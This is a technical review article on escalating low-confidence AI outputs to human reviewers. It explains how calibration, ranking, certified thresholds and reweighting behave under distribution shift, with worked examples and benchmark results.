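# Escalating Low-Confidence AI Outputs to Humans: How It Fails Under Distribution Shift

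## How confidence-based escalation works and what distribution shift means

In confidence-based escalation, an AI system acts alone when its confidence is high and passes the remaining cases to a human overseer. A moderation system, for example, might remove plainly abusive posts by itself and leave the doubtful ones to staff. Research papers mostly call the handover "deferral". In a closely related arrangement, called "selective prediction", a model answers only when its confidence clears a threshold. The idea dates back to at least 1957, when C. K. Chow analysed a reject option for character-recognition machines.

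The main argument for escalation is that it saves labour. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) starts from two unattractive options. A system that acts on every output lets every error through, and one that sends every output to a reviewer can go no faster than its reviewers. A confidence score allows a middle course, in which reviewers see only the outputs that score below a threshold. But developers build the score and choose the threshold using one collection of cases, and the system is then used on another. Distribution shift is the term researchers use for a difference between the two. An escalation scheme that worked well before such a shift may not work well after it.

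### From output to human reviewer

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, describe a typical pipeline, built for moderating online content. A large language model labels a post as breaking the policy, not breaking it, or inconclusive. A second, much smaller model then uses signals in that output to compute a confidence score between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the label is right. If the score reaches a threshold, the label stands without human review. Otherwise, the case goes to a human reviewer.

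For each case, the system may accept a correct label, accept a wrong one and miss the error, escalate a wrong one so a reviewer can fix it, or escalate a correct one and waste the reviewer's time. Bachar and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.35 to 0.70 on a fifth of their training data, chose the one with the lowest combined cost of reviews and errors, and froze it for the final test. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) also weighs the cost of a review against the cost of an error, for language-model agents. Freezing the threshold is normal practice, but it leads to problems under distribution shift.

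The score itself can come from several places:

- **Output probabilities.** A classifier assigns a probability to each possible label, and the highest one can serve as the score. For a language model, developers often average the probabilities of the tokens (word fragments) that make up the answer.
- **Agreement.** The system can answer the same question several times, or developers can train several models (an ensemble) and compare their outputs. Disagreement counts as doubt. This costs more, since every case needs repeated computation.
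- **Stated confidence.** The developer simply asks the model how sure it is.
- **Probes.** A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations to predict whether its answer is correct. The one that Alves and Vermeersch built has 2,305 parameters and reads the last layer of a language model. Probes need access to those internals, as well as a stock of answers already marked right or wrong.

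Developers can also combine these. The smaller model in the moderation pipeline uses both output probabilities and stated confidence. The decision rule is the same whatever the source. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) give it in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*: return the prediction if g(x) ≥ τ, otherwise abstain, where g(x) is the score for input x and τ is the threshold. A reason for human review can therefore trigger escalation only if it is reflected in the score.

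### Measuring the gate and measuring the score

The gate's coverage is the share of cases that the AI system handles without escalation, and its selective risk is the error rate among those cases. Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually raises selective risk too, so developers look for a threshold that gives tolerable risk at useful coverage. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a paper on decision models that can abstain, writes selective risk as R_D(τ), where D is the distribution the cases come from. A threshold's selective risk is defined only for a particular distribution of cases.

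Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and observed accuracy, so 80% of the answers with a confidence score of 0.8 should be right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It groups answers into bins by score and averages the gap between each bin's average score and its share of correct answers, giving fuller bins more weight. An ECE of zero is perfect. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct output gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ordering. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) note in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* that ranking depends only on relative confidence, while calibration depends on the absolute values.

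A score can do well on calibration and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A score that assigns 0.8 to every answer has a calibration error of zero, but its AUROC is 0.5, and any threshold either accepts or escalates all 100 answers. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) use a constant score like this in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* to make the point that calibration alone does not make a score informative. A score that assigns 0.6 to each correct answer and 0.5 to each wrong one is poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.42, but its AUROC is 1, and a threshold of 0.55 accepts the 80 correct answers and escalates the 20 wrong ones.

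Real scores show a milder version of the same split. Alves and Vermeersch compared eight of them on roughly 10,700 answers from a small, open two-billion-parameter model, nearly all to reading-comprehension questions. The model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.07 and an AUROC of 0.57. Their probe had a much worse ECE, 0.22, but a much better AUROC, 0.88. When they required the accepted answers to be 95% accurate, they could accept 62% of the answers using the probe and none using the stated confidence. They acknowledge that a larger model might describe its own certainty better, so the size of the gap may not carry over. Even so, a low calibration error is weak evidence that a score can be used to decide which answers to accept without human review.

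Bad calibration is also easier to repair than a poor ranking. A standard rescaling, fitted on labelled answers, cut the probe's ECE from 0.22 to 0.006 without changing its AUROC. Rabanser and Papernot explain that such rescaling cannot improve a poor ranking because it preserves the order of the scores, so the most confident 60% of cases, and the errors among them, stay the same. Calibration still matters because it determines whether a threshold such as 0.9 has the effect the developer intended. Both calibration and ranking usually deteriorate under distribution shift. Developers can adjust the threshold if they have fresh labels, but correcting the ranking requires a different score.

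### What can change

Statisticians classify distribution shift by which part of the data changes. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) sets out the standard scheme. Covariate shift is a change in the inputs, P(X), while the right answer for any given input, P(Y|X), stays the same. For example, when a hospital buys a new scanner, the images look different although the diseases are the same. Concept shift (or concept drift) is a change in P(Y|X), so the same input now has a different right answer. For example, when a platform rewrites its rules on medical claims, a post that used to be acceptable can become a violation. The scheme also includes label shift, in which the mix of right answers changes, as when a disease becomes more common.

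These changes affect an escalation gate differently. Covariate shift can raise or lower confidence scores. Rabanser (2025) notes in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* that the gate may start to abstain too often, or may wrongly accept cases unlike anything in its training data. Kamath and colleagues point out that models correctly answer a fair share of out-of-domain questions (those from a source absent from the training data), so a system that escalated all of them would be too cautious.

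Pure concept shift is harder to notice because the score depends only on the input and the model, and neither has changed. Coverage and the length of the review queue stay the same while selective risk rises. Monitoring the scores can't reveal the shift, so somebody has to check the model's answers against the new correct ones.

In practice the two kinds occur together and can be hard to tell apart. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that the usual definition of concept shift fails when new inputs fall outside the range of the old ones. The definition measures how the right answer for an input has changed, but an input that could never have occurred before has no earlier answer to compare.

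Reviewers can also change. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, hold the task fixed and let the reviewer's accuracy vary over time. They cite a mammography study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly read as healthy, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. They also found nine annotators in an image-labelling dataset who had passed the attention checks but lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy between the first and second halves of their sessions. This is not strictly a shift in the data. Coverage and selective risk do not change, because both concern the cases that no reviewer sees. But the outcomes of escalated cases get worse, and a system that assumes a reliable reviewer will keep escalating them.

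### A longer queue with more missed errors

In a hypothetical example, a system handles 1,000 cases before a distribution shift and 1,000 after it, using the same confidence threshold. Before the shift, it accepts 800 cases, of which 16 are wrong, and escalates 200. After the shift, it accepts 700, of which 140 are wrong, and escalates 300. Selective risk, the error rate among accepted cases, has risen from 2% to 20%. Coverage has fallen from 80% to 70%, so reviewers receive 50% more cases. A manager watching only the review queue might wrongly conclude that the system has detected the unfamiliar material and become more cautious.

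The length of the queue alone cannot show whether errors are being caught. If 60 of the 300 escalated cases are wrong, the error rate is 20% among both the escalated and the accepted cases, and the score has done no better than random selection. If 250 of the 300 are wrong, the score is still useful for finding errors, but the model has become very bad at its task. The queue length and the selective risk are the same in both scenarios.

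It helps to write out what selective risk is made of. Let e be the model's overall error rate, d the share of its errors that the gate escalates, and a the share of its correct outputs that the gate accepts. Then

selective risk = e(1 − d) / [e(1 − d) + (1 − e)a]

so the risk can rise because the gate has got worse at picking out errors, or simply because there are more errors to pick out.

Alves and Vermeersch report a real case that resembles the invented one. They tested their probe, with its threshold fixed at 0.5, on six question-answering datasets that it had not seen in training. The model's error rate rose from 19% to 35%. Their figures imply that the share of answers going to a person rose from about 35% to 53%, while selective risk rose from 5% to 12%. The gate still escalated more than four-fifths of the errors, about the same share as before. Putting the new error rate into the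 formula and leaving the other two terms at their old values already gives a selective risk of about 11%. Alves and Vermeersch do not separate the effect of the higher error rate from that of changes in the other two terms, but the arithmetic suggests that the gate fell short of the promised 95% accuracy mainly because the model was wrong more often. They could restore the 95% by choosing a new threshold on the new data, but this reduced coverage to 21%, compared with 62% on familiar material.

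### Two failures, and what the score is reading

Escalation can therefore fail in two ways under shift. One is the missed error, a wrong output with a high score that never reaches a person. The other is overload, in which the system sends people more requests than they can answer in time, as happened with Waymo's driverless taxis when a blackout darkened San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025. The two can occur together. If the reviewers in the 1,000-case example have time for only 250 cases, 50 go unanswered while 140 errors never reach them. Raising the threshold would catch more of those errors but lengthen the queue, and lowering it would do the reverse.

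Overload and missed errors also differ in how soon people notice them. Overload shows up immediately in waiting times, but missed errors are among the cases nobody checks, so they may surface only as complaints or accidents. Alves and Vermeersch therefore recommend that people also review a sample of the high-confidence answers, which the gate would never send them.

Whether a confidence score stays reliable after a shift depends a good deal on what it measures. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of information that can predict a language model's errors. Model-side information is about the state of the particular model, such as whether it holds the fact that a question asks for. Question-side information comes from the question alone. If a model is strong in science and weak in history,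 a predictor can do well by assigning low confidence to history questions. If a dataset mixes yes-or-no questions with open-ended ones, a predictor can learn to assign higher confidence to the yes-or-no questions, which a model gets right half the time by guessing.

Such input-side shortcuts have a respectable AUROC on the data where they were learned, but they also escalate history questions that the model can answer and let through science questions that it can't. Some shortcuts also work on other datasets, since yes-or-no questions are easier to guess in any of them. But a score based on which topics went badly in one dataset is of little use when the topics change, while a score that reflects whether the model has learned the fact may still work. A good result on familiar data isn't enough to distinguish between these two kinds of score.

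## What theory guarantees for an escalation threshold when the data change

The simplest theory of escalation compares costs. Suppose an uncaught error costs $10, a review costs $1, and the reviewer never makes a mistake. If the model's output has a probability p of being wrong, accepting it costs $10p on average. Escalation is cheaper when 10p > 1, so the system should escalate whenever the chance of error exceeds 10%. Statisticians call this Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow.

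Real reviewers make mistakes, which raises the cut-off. If the reviewer errs on 10% of cases, an escalation costs 1 for the review plus an average of 10 × 0.1 = 1 for the reviewer's errors. The system should then escalate only when 10p > 2, a cut-off of 20%. In general, if an error costs L, a review costs c and the reviewer's error rate is q, escalation pays when

p > c/L + q

With a calibrated score, the two cut-offs correspond to confidence thresholds of 0.9 and 0.8.

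A distribution shift can change the reviewer's error rate and the cost of review as well as p. If unfamiliar cases push the reviewer's error rate from 10% to 30%, the cut-off rises from 20% to 40%. A backlog that triples the cost of each review has the same effect. A threshold that was right before the shift can therefore be wrong after it, even if the confidence score is still accurate.

### When the model's confidence is enough

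The formula above treats the reviewer as equally reliable on every case. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, drop that assumption. They study cascades, in which a cheap model passes difficult cases to a more expensive one, but the mathematics is the same when the second decision-maker is a person. The best rule is to defer on input x when

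η₂(x) − η₁(x) > c

where η₁(x) and η₂(x) are the chances that the first and second decision-makers are right about x, and c is now the cost of deferring as a fraction of the cost of an error. Chow's rule is the special case in which η₂ is always 1.

An ordinary confidence gate uses only an estimate of η₁. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that this loses nothing if η₁ and η₁ − η₂ rank the cases in the same order, which they do when the reviewer's error rate is the same for every case. Otherwise, the gate can escalate the wrong cases. For example, the model might have a 60% chance of being right about one case and an 80% chance for another, while the reviewer's chances are 55% and 99%. A confidence threshold escalates the first case before the second, although review lowers the chance of a correct decision by 5 percentage points in the first case and raises it by 19 in the second.

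Jitkrittum and colleagues produced this failure with pairs of image classifiers. In one experiment, they trained the second classifier on every dog picture but only 2% or 4% of the others. Confidence-based deferral kept sending it non-dog pictures, and a rule that also used the second classifier's confidence did clearly better. When the second classifier had trained on all the pictures, the two rules performed about equally well. Mislabelled data caused a similar problem, because confidence-based deferral used up deferrals on cases that neither classifier could get right.

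Another experiment tested a distribution shift. Both classifiers were trained on a version of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, in which some classes had 500 training images and others only 50. The test set had equal numbers of each class. The larger classifier coped better with the rare classes, but the smaller one's confidence did not reflect this. Escalation worked better when the confidence threshold was replaced by a small network trained to predict where the larger classifier would do better, and the advantage was clearer when more classes were rare. Such a network can also fail on new data, and in one of the dog experiments it overfitted badly. Human reviewers are also unlikely to have a constant error rate, since they too find some cases harder than others.

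The same framework can include a limit on reviewers' time. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, minimising errors while deferring at most a fixed share of cases is equivalent to minimising errors plus some penalty c for each deferral. The penalty that matches a given capacity depends on the mix of cases, so after a shift the old penalty may produce far more escalations than the reviewers can handle, or too few to keep them busy.

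### A calibrated score and a new mix of inputs

All these rules need the chance of error for the particular case. A calibrated score provides something weaker, the average chance of error over all cases with that score. The difference matters under covariate shift, as one can see by writing selective risk as a conditional expectation, as Dong and Shinnou (2026) do in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*. With D again standing for the distribution of cases,

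R_D(τ) = E_D[err(X) | s(X) ≥ τ] = E_D[err(X) · 1{s(X) ≥ τ}] / P_D(s(X) ≥ τ)

Here s(X) is the confidence score, err(X) is the model's chance of error on input X, and 1{…} equals 1 for accepted cases and 0 for the rest. Pure covariate shift leaves err(x) and s(x) unchanged for every input x, but it changes D and therefore each input's weight in the average.

Suppose two types of input, A and B, both get a score of 0.9, but the model is right on 98% of A and 50% of B. If there are five A inputs for every B, accuracy is (5 × 0.98 + 0.50) / 6 = 90%, so the model is calibrated at that score. If the mix changes to one A for every five B, accuracy falls to (0.98 + 5 × 0.50) / 6 = 58%, even though the model and the right answer to each input are the same.

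With the costs from Chow's rule and a flawless reviewer, accepting six of these cases costs an average of 6 units before the shift, the same as reviewing all six. After the shift, accepting them costs about 25 units. A system that could tell the types apart would accept A and escalate B, which would cost 2 units before the shift and 5.2 after it.

Scores of 0.98 for A and 0.50 for B would stay calibrated under any mix. A score is multicalibrated if it is calibrated within each of many groups of inputs as well as overall. Rabanser and Papernot describe a way to look for violations, based on a theorem by Gollakota and colleagues. The developer trains a second predictor to forecast the model's errors from its inputs or internal features. If this predictor forecasts errors better than the model's own confidence does, the confidence score must assign similar values to cases of different difficulty.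 Rabanser and Papernot found little room for improvement on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, but a good deal on CIFAR-100. The method can only find differences that appear in the labelled data, so it doesn't protect against types of input that first appear after deployment.

### Guarantees and exchangeability

Developers cannot observe the true selective risk and have to estimate it from labelled calibration cases. Several methods provide a guarantee that allows for bad luck in that sample. In Dong and Shinnou's version, the developer fixes K candidate thresholds in advance. For each one, they count the n calibration answers that it would accept and the k of those that are wrong, then compute an upper bound on the selective risk. One option, based on Hoeffding's inequality, is

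k/n + √(ln(K/δ) / 2n)

where δ is the tolerated chance that the guarantee fails. Of the thresholds whose bound is no higher than the target, the developer picks the one that accepts the most answers. If there are none, the method reports that the target is unattainable.

For example, suppose a threshold accepts 1,000 calibration answers, of which 60 are wrong, and δ is 5%. If it is the only candidate, the bound is 9.9%, which meets a 10% target. If it is one of 20 candidates, the bound is 11.5%, and it fails. An exact binomial interval, which Dong and Shinnou also offer, is tighter and would let it pass. (Their theorem requires the correction for multiple candidates, but their printed algorithm omits it.)

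Conformal prediction, a related family of methods, usually produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It builds the set by comparing how unusual each possible answer looks with how unusual the right answers looked on calibration cases. A developer could accept a case whenever the set contains a single answer, but this would not guarantee 90% accuracy among the accepted cases. If half of all cases have single-answer sets, and the 10% of sets that miss the right answer are all among them, selective risk is 20%. Conformal risk control, which Kotte (2026) studies in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, instead tunes the threshold to limit the error among accepted outputs.

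These guarantees all assume exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration cases and the new case together would not change any probabilities. Dong and Shinnou take this to require that calibration and deployment data have the same distribution and that the model stays fixed. Updating the model can therefore void the guarantee, as can a change in the users. When Kotte calibrated thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another, the error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases. A version that kept adjusting the threshold in response to observed errors did no better, but that result deserves less weight because the update rule as printed lowers the threshold after an error, which would make the system accept more outputs.

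Kotte also derives a limit that applies to any method. Let μ be the model's overall error rate, α the target for selective risk and p the share of cases accepted. Accepted cases contribute errors on at most αp of all cases, and escalated cases on at most 1 − p, so μ ≤ αp + (1 − p). It follows that

share escalated ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

With the error rates that Alves and Vermeersch measured and a 5% target, the formula implies that even a perfect score must escalate at least 15% of the familiar questions and 32% of the unfamiliar ones. Their probe needed to escalate 38% and 79%, so a better score could have reduced escalations considerably. When a shift makes the model worse, the only ways to hold selective risk steady are to escalate more or to improve the model.

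### Reweighting the old data

If only the mix of inputs has changed, a developer can sometimes correct for it without new labels. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) introduced a method that weights each calibration case by the likelihood ratio w(x), which measures how much more common an input is in deployment than in calibration. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates the idea with two groups whose frequencies change, much like A and B. In the example above, A falls from five-sixths of the cases to one-sixth, so its weight is 0.2, while the weight of B is 5. Applied to the old calibration data, these weights give an accuracy of

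(5 × 0.2 × 0.98 + 1 × 5 × 0.50) / (5 × 0.2 + 1 × 5) = 58%

which is the correct figure for the new mix.

The correction works only if the right answers have not changed and the developer knows the likelihood ratio or can estimate it well. Every kind of input seen in deployment must also have had some chance of appearing in calibration, a requirement that *JAWS* (2022) states as absolute continuity. If a type C turns up that the calibration data never contained, the correction has no examples of it to reweight. Some systems add a separate gate that escalates inputs too far from the familiar data.

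Reweighting also makes the sample less informative, as *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) points out. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is (Σw)² / Σw². With 500 calibration cases of type A and 100 of type B, the weights above give an effective size of about 143, because most of the labels concern a type of input that has become rare.

In practice the likelihood ratio is seldom known. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) examines how much this matters when an operator wants to guarantee both a limit on selective risk and a minimum coverage. Without the coverage requirement, a system could meet any risk limit by escalating almost everything. The paper's method either certifies a threshold that meets both requirements or refuses to certify any. Checking the risk requires labelled old cases, but unlabelled new cases are enough to check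 the coverage. When a threshold only just meets the requirements, halving the margin by which it does so roughly quadruples the number of labels needed.

Liu and colleagues prove that if the developer knows only an upper limit on the likelihood ratio, no method can reliably certify both promises for every possible covariate shift, however much data it has. Their method therefore requires the developer to divide the inputs into groups in advance and assume that the shift changes only how common each group is. For this to work, A and B would have to be in different groups. In 1,024 synthetic settings, the method certified a threshold in 583 when it had the true ratios and in 8 when it had to estimate them. None of these certificates was wrong. When they tried to transfer a threshold from questions about Wikipedia articles to questions about news stories, the method did not certify one. A later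 diagnosis suggested that no available threshold could have satisfied both promises.

*SHIFT-JEV* takes a different approach, with a separate certified threshold for each known kind of data. The guarantee holds if the calibration and test cases of that kind are exchangeable, and the paper states that no such guarantee is possible for unseen shifts. Its experiments measured how often error rates exceeded a 10% target on nine shifted test sets, with three training runs for each of two language models:

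| Score and threshold rule | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Highest output probability, certified threshold | 15 of 27 | 5 of 27 |
| Learned uncertainty score, certified threshold | 5 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Conformal sets, accepted when they hold one answer | 14 of 27 | 9 of 27 |

The first two rows use the same certification procedure, so the gap between them comes from the choice of score, and it is larger for the smaller model. The learned score had an advantage because it was trained partly on two other datasets that stood in for a shift. Applying a stricter threshold to inputs that looked unfamiliar had little effect. The full system never exceeded the 5% target, but only because it answered almost none of the shifted cases.

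### Scores based on a likelihood ratio

Likelihood ratios can also provide a better score. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, treat escalation as a statistical test of whether the model's answer is right. The Neyman–Pearson lemma for such tests shows that the best score is p_c(x) / p_w(x), where p_c and p_w are the densities of the inputs that the model gets right and wrong. Among all rules that escalate a given share of the correct answers, a threshold on this ratio accepts the fewest wrong ones.

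By Bayes' rule, the ratio equals the odds that the model is right about x, multiplied by a constant, so ranking cases by the ratio also ranks them by the model's chance of being right. Heng and Soh conclude that ordinary softmax confidence, the highest probability that a classifier assigns to any label, is already optimal if it is calibrated for each individual input. The shared score of 0.9 for A and B would fail that condition. A score that met it would still rank cases correctly under pure covariate shift, because each input's chance of a correct answer stays the same.

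The true ratio is unknown, so Heng and Soh estimate it from the training examples. Their Δ-KNN score compares an input's distance from the nearest examples the model got right with its distance from the nearest ones it got wrong. Δ-MDS makes a similar comparison using bell-shaped distributions fitted to the two groups. The distances are between the model's internal representations of the inputs. For an input unlike any training example, both scores are extrapolations.

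They tested the scores on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and six variants that include sketches and corrupted images. Their main measure is 0 for a perfect ranking and about 1 for a random one. With the image model CLIP, softmax confidence averaged 0.387 and Δ-KNN 0.225. The gap between the model's two highest raw outputs, a much simpler score that needs no training examples, averaged 0.200, and combining it with Δ-KNN gave 0.163. The combination also improved the ranking on ordinary ImageNet, from 0.542 to 0.187, so much of the gain is unrelated to shift. On shifted Amazon product reviews, the best of the new scores was only slightly better than softmax confidence, at 0.387 compared with 0.401. Likelihood ratios are a sound target for a score, but how closely an estimate approaches that target varies a lot between tasks. Even with a better ranking, the developer still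 doesn't know where to set the threshold after a shift.

### The distance from a perfect ranking

Rabanser and Papernot measure how far a real selective classifier is from a perfect one, which would accept every correct output before any wrong one. If the model's overall accuracy is a, the perfect version has an accuracy of 1 at any coverage c up to a, and a/c beyond that. The gap at coverage c is the perfect accuracy minus the actual accuracy of the accepted outputs. They bound this gap by the sum of five terms:

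- noise in the right answers themselves, which no model could predict
- approximation error, from a model too limited for the task
- ranking error, from accepting the wrong cases
- statistical noise, from a finite sample
- a remainder that includes imperfect training and distribution shift.

The example of A and B shows what the ranking term measures. Suppose the system accepts one-sixth of the cases. It would do best to accept only A, which would give 98% accuracy. Because the two types have the same score, it must choose at random, so its accuracy is 90% under the old mix, a ranking error of 8 percentage points. Under the new mix its accuracy is 58%, a ranking error of 40 points. A shift can therefore enlarge the ranking term as well as the remainder. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that their terms can interact, which makes it hard to say how much of a given gap is due to shift.

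Rabanser and Papernot tested the effect of shift on CIFAR-10C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and snow, to the CIFAR-10 photographs. As the corruption became more severe, accuracy fell further below the perfect curve. The gap was also substantial on Camelyon17, a cancer-detection dataset with test images from a different hospital system. They conclude that abstention no longer picks out the easy inputs. Confident errors did become more common, but the gap can grow just because the model is less accurate, even if the ranking is no worse. At 50% coverage, a score that ranks cases at random has a gap of 10 points if the model is 90% accurate and 42 points if it is 58% accurate.

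### What unlabelled data cannot reveal

Now suppose the mix stays at five A to one B, but a change in the rules cuts the model's accuracy on A from 98% to 60%. Accuracy at a score of 0.9 falls to 58%, as it did when the mix changed. This time reweighting doesn't help, because both types are as common as before, so every likelihood ratio is 1 and the old calibration data still give an accuracy of 90%. A more sophisticated method that used only unlabelled data would have the same problem, because this kind of concept shift doesn't change the inputs, outputs or scores.

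Unlabelled data can reveal other kinds of shift if the monitor measures something that the shift changes. One monitor in *SHIFT-JEV* compared how often the model predicted each label with the usual frequencies. It detected 95–99% of changes in the mix of right answers, which monitors based on confidence or on the input text missed. Another experiment deleted the right answer from the list of options, so that every choice was wrong. The system's measure of unfamiliarity did not change, because it used only the text of the case and not the options, and the system answered about 60% of these questions.

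Developers can bound the current selective risk with a fairly small number of fresh labels, but not with unlabelled data alone. If reviewers check a random sample of 59 recently accepted outputs and find no errors, the developer can be 95% confident that selective risk is now below 5%. If it were 5% or higher, the chance of 59 correct outputs in a row would be less than 5%. This calculation does not depend on the old calibration data, but it requires reviewers who apply the current rules correctly and a selective risk that holds steady while they collect the sample.

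## Benchmark experiments on confidence under shift

A confidence score causes problems when it is similar for familiar and unfamiliar cases even though the model is much better at the familiar ones. In 2020 Kamath and colleagues measured the effect. They trained BERT, an early language model, on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages in which every answer is a phrase from the passage. They then tested it on an equal mixture of SQuAD questions and questions from one of five other datasets, whose passages came from sources such as news stories and web searches. The model answered 81% of the SQuAD questions correctly, but only 18% to 48% of those from the other datasets.

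When the model gave its answer a probability of 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on the SQuAD half of the mixture and 45% of the time on the unfamiliar half. A single threshold therefore escalates too many SQuAD questions and too few unfamiliar ones.

To correct this, Kamath and colleagues trained a second model, called a calibrator, to predict whether BERT's answer was right. Its inputs were the five highest output probabilities, the length of the passage and the length of the answer. They trained one version on SQuAD alone and another on SQuAD plus a dataset that was unfamiliar to BERT but different from the unfamiliar one in the test. They then measured the share of questions each method could answer while keeping those answers 80% accurate, averaged over all 20 pairings of datasets. The share was 48.2% with raw probabilities, 53.7% with the calibrator trained on SQuAD alone, and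 56.1% with the calibrator trained on two datasets. A perfect ranking would have reached 74.9%, so the best calibrator closed a little under a third of the gap between raw probabilities and a perfect ranking. At 90% accuracy, the best calibrator reached 29%, while a perfect ranking would have reached 67%.

These figures compare rankings. Finding the threshold that gives exactly 80% accuracy requires labels from the test mixture, so the experiment doesn't show that a threshold fixed on SQuAD would have achieved 80% accuracy on that mixture.

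Removing passage length from the best calibrator lowered its coverage from 56.1% to 51.7%, whereas removing answer length made almost no difference. Kamath and colleagues explain that a longer passage contains more possible wrong answers and that typical lengths differ a lot between datasets. The second reason makes passage length a shortcut based on the input, yet it still helped on a dataset absent from the calibrator's training. Input features can evidently carry over when the training data span several sources, although the benefit depended on which sources. TriviaQA and SearchQA, which both use snippets from the web, helped each other most. No dataset helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Passage length also could not replace the model's own probabilities, since coverage fell to 24.6% without them.

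When the test contained only SQuAD questions, or only unfamiliar ones, raw probabilities did about as well as the calibrator, so BERT's probabilities could rank answers within a single source. The problem arose when the test mixed the two sources. BERT was miscalibrated to a different degree on each, which put their answers in the wrong order relative to each other. Miscalibration that affects some cases more than others therefore causes ranking errors when a system applies the same confidence threshold to all of them.

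### Standard remedies on corrupted images

Much of the evidence on shift comes from corrupted images, because researchers can make an image steadily less familiar by adding noise or blur. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) applied 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths to the photographs in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It compared several ways of obtaining a confidence score, including temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw outputs by a constant fitted on familiar data, and an ensemble, which averages the probabilities from ten separately trained networks.

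With little or no distortion, the methods had similarly low calibration errors. As the distortion grew, every method became less accurate and less well calibrated, so good calibration on familiar data did not guarantee good calibration after the shift. Temperature scaling lost most of its advantage, while ensembles held up best. Most of the ensembles' benefit came from the first five networks, and a single network with twice as many filters did not provide the same benefit.

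In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on satellite and aerial images. They trained a linear classifier on top of each of 16 encoders (networks that turn an image into a list of numbers), leaving the encoders unchanged. Eight had been pretrained on satellite or aerial images and seven on ordinary photographs, and one was an untrained baseline. The main tests used four classification datasets, with simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur at five levels of severity.

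Average accuracy fell from 84% on clean images to 34% under medium cloud and 15% under the heaviest cloud, which covered nearly the whole image. Almost every model became overconfident. Under medium cloud, the expected calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.40 for encoders pretrained on satellite images and from 0.04 to 0.24 for those pretrained on ordinary photographs. The encoders' ranking by calibration error on clean images barely predicted their ranking under medium cloud.

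Lehmann and colleagues tried three remedies:

- **Temperature scaling** had no useful effect under cloud. For the satellite encoders the average error went from 0.400 to 0.403, which is unsurprising because the constant had been fitted on clear images.
- **Ensembles** helped somewhat under medium cloud, but unevenly, and under the heaviest cloud they made calibration worse for six of the 15 pretrained encoders. The five members were linear classifiers that shared an encoder, so they had less room to disagree than the separately trained networks in Ovadia and colleagues' experiment.
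- **A Gaussian-process probe**, which replaces the linear classifier with a distribution over possible classifiers, roughly halved the calibration error under heavy cloud. It also tripled the error on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108.

Another approach is to alter the input slightly and check whether the prediction stays the same. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) tested this on 19 kinds of image corruption. Confidence was most inflated under noise, exceeding accuracy by an average of 38 percentage points, and the consistency check was also most useful there. Blurring the image worked best. It removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes after blurring was probably caused by the noise. But the gain depended on labelled examples of the same corruption, which a deployed system usually lacks, so the paper concludes that the check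 helps only under a shift that developers have already observed and labelled.

### What escalation gains under heavy cloud

Lehmann and colleagues also tested escalation by removing the 10% of images with the lowest confidence and measuring how much accuracy improved on the rest. The gain shrank towards zero as the corruption became more severe, and for a few encoders it turned slightly negative. They conclude that confidence-based escalation cannot catch errors the model makes with high confidence.

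The shrinking gain is weaker evidence than it looks, because the largest possible gain also shrinks as accuracy falls. If a model has accuracy a and its confidence score ranks every wrong answer below every right one, dropping the lowest-scored tenth of cases would raise accuracy to a/0.9. That is a gain of 9 percentage points at 84% accuracy but less than 2 at 15%, so even a perfect ranking would yield almost no gain under the heaviest cloud.

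A second measure in the same study gives a better idea of the ranking. It is the area between the model's actual curve of selective risk against coverage and the curve for a perfect ranking. This excess area also depends on accuracy, so it needs a yardstick. A random ranking has a selective risk of 1 − a at every coverage c. Subtracting the area under the perfect curve, described in the previous section, gives its excess area:

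(1 − a) − ∫ₐ¹ (1 − a/c) dc = −a ln a

Dividing the reported excess by this amount gives a scale on which 0 is perfect and 1 is random:

| Images | Mean accuracy | Reported excess area | Excess area of a random ranking | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84% | 0.038 | 0.146 | 0.26 |
| Medium cloud | 34% | 0.187 | 0.367 | 0.51 |
| Heaviest cloud | 15% | 0.201 | 0.285 | 0.71 |

The ratios are rough because the inputs are averages over many models and datasets. But they suggest that the ranking got much worse along with the calibration, and that it was still somewhat informative under the heaviest cloud. A better ranking could not have fixed the system at that point, because by Kotte's bound from the previous section, a model with 15% accuracy must escalate at least 83% of its cases to bring selective risk down to 10%.

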